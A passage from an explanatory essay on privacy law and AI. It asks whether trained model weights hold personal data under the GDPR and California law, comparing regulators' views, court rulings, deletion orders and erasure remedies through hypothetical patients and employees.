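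California also requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems released or substantially changed since 2022. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether they contain personal information.

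The law uses the state privacy act's definition of personal information, which excludes publicly available information. A developer who considered every scraped résumé publicly available could therefore answer that its dataset contained no personal information, even if many résumés identified real people. The summary also does not have to identify individual documents, so Tarrant would not learn from it whether his contract was in the dataset. He could learn that a developer had bought company records, which would at least give him a reason to ask.

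Since July 2026, Connecticut's privacy law has required businesses to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data for training large language models. The requirement also applies to companies that supply data to developers.

### Enforcement

Under the GDPR, regulators can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, the FTC has required deletion of models as well as training data. It accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition, and a 2021 settlement required the company to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

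Individuals have weaker tools than regulators. The €200 award in the German employment case would not cover much legal work, although many small claims could be expensive for a company. Tarrant would also have to show that the developer trained on his contract, and a positive membership test may be weak evidence. A European regulator can order the developer to hand over its training files, then search them for his name.

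## Whether a trained model itself holds personal data

Suppose a hospital trains a model on Joan Pellow's discharge letter and later deletes every copy. If the model's weights count as personal data, Pellow still has rights over them under the GDPR, and the hospital needs a legal basis to store or share them. If the weights don't count, her rights cover only the training files, what people type into the model and what it outputs.

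European regulators have given different answers. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority, HmbBfDI, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model stores no personal data. In December 2024, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024* that the answer depends on how likely it is that someone can extract personal data from the particular model. National regulators should take "utmost account" of the opinion, but it does not bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice does not seem to have ruled on the question.

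The table shows what each answer would mean for Pellow and the hospital.

| Issue | Weights hold no personal data | Weights hold her data |
|---|---|---|
| Access | She can ask for training files, inputs and outputs about her | She can also ask what the model has retained |
| Correction | The hospital corrects outputs | The duty extends to a wrong detail in the weights |
| Erasure | The hospital deletes files and outputs | The duty can extend to the weights |
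| Storing and sharing the weights | The GDPR does not apply | Both need a legal ground and, for a diagnosis, an Article 9 exception |
| Using a model that someone else trained unlawfully | The user is not affected | The user has to check how the developer got the data |

### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

According to HmbBfDI, a language model's tokeniser cuts the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts numbers that reflect how such fragments follow one another. On this account, the model does not store the name itself.

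Under EU law, personal data must relate to a person. The Court of Justice has found that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers can meet this test, and all of these point to a particular person or their property. Hamburg's data protection authority considers that neither a fragment like "ller" nor the probability that it follows "Mü" points to a person or their property in this way.

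The authority accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training data, but doubts this proves that the models store the data in the legal sense. An output can match a training record by chance. Extraction typically requires a targeted attack, and a means of identification counts legally only if it is lawful and takes proportionate effort. Attackers need expertise and must have the original training data to check their results, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

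The point about chance matches is sound, but the one about attacks is weaker for document models. When Xu and colleagues submitted blank images to a LLaVA-1.5 model fine-tuned on identity documents, it output names with matching document numbers. A clerk could submit a blank image by accident.

The argument about fragments is too broad. Hamburg says the answer does not depend on the means available to whoever holds the model, so its conclusion would stand even if the model output Pellow's diagnosis to everyone who asked. The argument would also exclude a compressed copy of her letter, which contains no readable name but is clearly personal data.

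### The EDPB's test

The EDPB reasons that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so regulators must assess each model individually.

Some models can never count as anonymous, because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. One example is a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. A document model is meant to read new pages, so it normally faces a two-part test. Using all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, there must be only an "insignificant" likelihood of:

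1. extracting a training subject's personal data directly from the model; and
2. obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

This must hold for every person in the training data, so a low average risk is not enough. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 exposed less than 1% of the people in its training data, but that would still be enough for it to fail this requirement.

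The opinion gives no number for "insignificant". Regulators should consider how unusual the training records are, who can use the model, what else those people know, and how much time and money they would need to extract personal data. A public model may need to withstand more attacks than one that only employees can use. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If a developer can't document effective measures, the regulator may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything.

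Businesses object that this standard is hard to meet. Kathryn Wynn, a partner at the law firm Pinsent Masons, says the threshold for anonymity keeps changing because re-identification gets easier as technology improves. She suggests that lawmakers could exempt data inside models. She also points out that companies don't necessarily use such data to make decisions about anyone. That is true of Pellow's letter, but an employer who learned her diagnosis from the model could still use it against her.

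### Prompts as keys

In *AI in EU Law*, the law professor Hacker (2026) compares a model's weights to encrypted data and prompts to the keys that decrypt it. In his view, the weights are personal data if someone is reasonably likely to use such a key, even accidentally. He thinks this will often be true of current language models, because simple prompts can extract personal details from them.

HmbBfDI had rejected the comparison with encryption because no key restores the whole training set. This is technically correct, but one prompt that recovers her diagnosis is enough to support Pellow's claim.

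The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) also treats the prompt as the key, and adds that how likely the prompt is to be used must be judged for each application. The same model could then hold personal data in a public chatbot but not in a program that sends it one fixed instruction and returns only a document's type.

### Personal data for one holder and not another

The Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned written comments, not AI. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing EU banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and did not tell the people who had written them.

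According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), opinions necessarily relate to the people who express them. The court also found that pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person", because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected their data could identify them at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board therefore had that duty even if Deloitte, which received the data, could not identify anyone.

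Lewis Silkin's *It's nothing personal* (2025) says the second finding departs from the assumption that data is personal whenever anyone holds the key. The finding also brings EU law closer to the UK regulator's approach, which matters for two British documents.

If a model outputs "Joan Pellow, epilepsy", the name identifies her to anyone, so the ruling does not help the developer. The ruling could help if the hospital had replaced her name with "Patient 4417" before training. The weights might then hold personal data for the hospital, which has the list of codes, but not for a company that receives the model. The hospital would still have to tell its patients about the transfer. If the letters kept the clinic's name and visit dates, the weights might also hold personal data for the company, depending on whether it could realistically find out who attended.

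The EDPB is revising its general guidance in the draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou (2026) writes in *It's all 'relative'* that the draft assesses data separately for each recipient. Using the example of genetic data, she warns that even if relatives do not receive a dataset, their information could still be used to identify someone in it. The same caution applies to Pellow's relatives, who may know when she saw her neurologist.

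Korff opposes changing the legal definition of personal data. According to Lawgent's summary of his October 2026 paper, he welcomes the withdrawal of the proposed change but says that attempts to revive it continue, and that the change would fundamentally undermine data protection in the EU. If the definition depended only on whether the holder could identify someone, a developer without the clinic's appointment book could more easily call its weights anonymous.

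### Copyright rulings as an analogy

Two courts have considered whether a model contains the works it was trained on, but their rulings concern copyright and are only analogies for privacy law. In November 2025, England's High Court held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works". Shortly afterwards, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI*. Hacker explains that the Munich court treated the model's parameters as a physical copy of the lyrics because users could make the lyrics perceptible with prompts. In March 2026, he noted that no appeal court had confirmed the ruling.

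The Munich reasoning resembles the EDPB's, since both depend on what someone can extract from the weights. It also undermines the claim that a model made of numbers can't contain a text. But copyright protects a work's wording, while privacy law protects facts about a person. A model could reveal that Pellow has epilepsy without reproducing any sentence of her letter. Reproducing only the letter's standard advice on driving need not reveal anything about her.

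Hacker would say the weights contain a copy of a work if a typical user could get the model to produce it with reasonable effort. The EDPB's test is stricter because it also covers people with direct access to the model.

### California's rule

In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* described the Hamburg finding as controversial. A month later, California took the opposite position in Assembly Bill 1008, which has been in force since January 2025. The law states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including compressed and encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

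The rule depends on what a system can output, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether fragments are data. But it doesn't specify how to delete a person's data from a model. The state's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so it may not cover a résumé that a developer scraped from someone else's website. The exclusions for publicly available information and for HIPAA records also apply to models.

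### A diagnosis for someone who knows the appointment

Suppose a model reveals Pellow's epilepsy only when the prompt includes her name, date of birth, clinic and last visit. Ronaghi and colleagues found something close to this in a text model trained on clinical notes.

If the hospital offers this model to the public, the model should fail the EDPB's test. A relative could find the appointment details in a reminder email and type them into the model, which would take no expertise or money and break no law. Hamburg's objection that attacks take disproportionate effort therefore does not apply here, and only its argument about fragments would keep the weights outside the GDPR.

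Pellow is identifiable from her name, and the new information is her diagnosis. This is still true if the relative already knows who she is, which the hospital might cite to argue that the model doesn't identify anyone.

A model available only to neurology staff is a harder case. They have the appointment details, but many can also open her file, so they may learn nothing new from the model. A billing clerk who knows the appointment details but is not allowed to read the letter would learn something from it. The hospital would have to test what such a clerk could obtain from the model, and whether outsiders could realistically get access to it.

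The model may also guess correct details about a patient. The EDPB mentions that people can extract inaccurate, statistically inferred data as well as accurate data, but this does not settle whether a correct guess about a patient in the training data shows that the weights hold her data. Comparing the model with one that never trained on her letters would give a clearer answer. Output that names her is personal data in either case.

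### A field that requires the weights

Suppose Halden Freight trained a model on its contracts, and only an attacker with the model's weights can recover Owen Tarrant's salary from it. Dentan and colleagues' attack on document models also requires the weights, and it recovered at most about 4% of hidden fields.

The EDPB says that an assessment of anonymity must consider direct access to the model. Limits on the model's outputs don't protect against someone who has the weights, because that person can ignore them, so the risk from direct access depends on who has the weights.

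If Halden Freight publishes the weights, anyone with a redacted copy of the contract can run the attack with few resources. Most answers would be wrong, and without the original the attacker could not tell which were right. This supports Hamburg's point about verification. But the EDPB's test includes probabilistic extraction, and a 4% chance of recovering someone's salary is hard to call insignificant. Halden Freight should treat the published weights as personal data unless its own tests show a much lower risk for every employee.

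If the weights stay on a secured company server, the only people with access may be engineers who can already read the contracts. Halden Freight would then have a better argument that the weights are anonymous, though it must also consider theft and accidental disclosure. The same weights could therefore become personal data when the company releases them. This is consistent with *EDPS v SRB*, in which the court accepted that the status of data can differ between holders.

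### Orders to delete a model

When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says that regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict processing, or order it to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. They may weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and the cost, and consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Retraining a small model fine-tuned on 5,000 letters is cheap, so a hospital would have little basis to call an erasure order excessive. The developer of a large general model could make a stronger case for a narrower remedy.

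A company that uses someone else's model must check appropriately that the developer did not train it unlawfully, for example by finding out whether the data came from a breach or a court has already found an infringement. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that this check takes considerable effort. Under the Hamburg view, the developer alone is responsible for unlawful training.

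The two regulators agree that if a model is actually anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, although the developer can still be sanctioned for the training. Developers therefore have an incentive to claim anonymity, which is why the EDPB insists on evidence.

In the United States, deletion orders do not depend on whether a model has memorised anything. The Everalbum settlement required the company to delete algorithms because of how it had obtained users' photos. The FTC secured similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose diet app had collected children's data without parental permission, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. Such orders are meant to stop companies from keeping what they built with data they had no right to use. All three were negotiated settlements with a regulator, and individuals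 can't use them to demand that a company delete a model. None concerned a model trained on documents.

### What erasure can mean

Deleting the scan is the simplest response to an erasure request, and both sides of the European dispute agree that the right to erasure covers training files. The hospital would also have to delete the OCR text and any questions and answers written from the letter. It may have to keep the original in Pellow's medical record, so she would be asking it to remove the training copy. Deleting these files is a complete remedy if it happens before training. The EDPB therefore suggests waiting a reasonable time between collecting data and training on it, so that people can object before then. Deleting the files after training doesn't change the model's weights.

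Retraining the model without the letter removes the letter's influence and is the only method that clearly satisfies an erasure duty that extends to the weights. The hospital would still need to test the new model for leaks about other patients.

Unlearning takes fewer resources, but it is harder to prove that it worked. The EDPB suggests letting people report memorised data and how to reproduce it, so that the developer can try to remove it. DRUF, the method that Xu and colleagues built for identity documents, still exposed five people in one test, so it would not show that the risk is insignificant for every person.

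Filtering outputs blocks disclosure of the detail but leaves it in the model. A filter for Pellow might need a list that pairs her name with "epilepsy", which would be a new record of what she wanted erased. The EDPB accepts filters as a way to reduce risk, but they don't make the weights anonymous.

The European Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would have given filtering a larger role. Its Recital 33 refers to sensitive data "memorised" in a model, which assumes that a model can hold such data. If removing the data would mean re-engineering the model, the developer could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others. Hacker objects that this seems to displace the rights to erasure and correction, and that such a large change belongs in an article, not a non-binding recital. The member states' version also allows protection instead of deletion, but only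 where deletion is technically impossible. That would be difficult to argue for a fine-tuned model that the hospital can retrain in a day.

Correction is a separate problem because the hospital can't look up and edit a field in the weights. If the model's output to a clerk says that Pellow has bipolar disorder, the model may have inferred this from the drug lamotrigine, and there may be no stored error to correct. The hospital can still correct the output and any file the clerk saved. Hacker would excuse trivial errors, such as a wrong birth date in casual text, but not the same error in an application for an identity card. By that standard, a wrong diagnosis in a patient's file needs correcting.

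None of these remedies works fully once the weights are public. *Generative AI and data protection* warns of uncontrolled downstream use of trained models. If the weights hold personal data, the GDPR generally requires the hospital to tell each recipient about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The hospital can publish a retrained model and ask people to switch, but it can't notify anonymous downloaders individually or remove Pellow's diagnosis from the copies they have.
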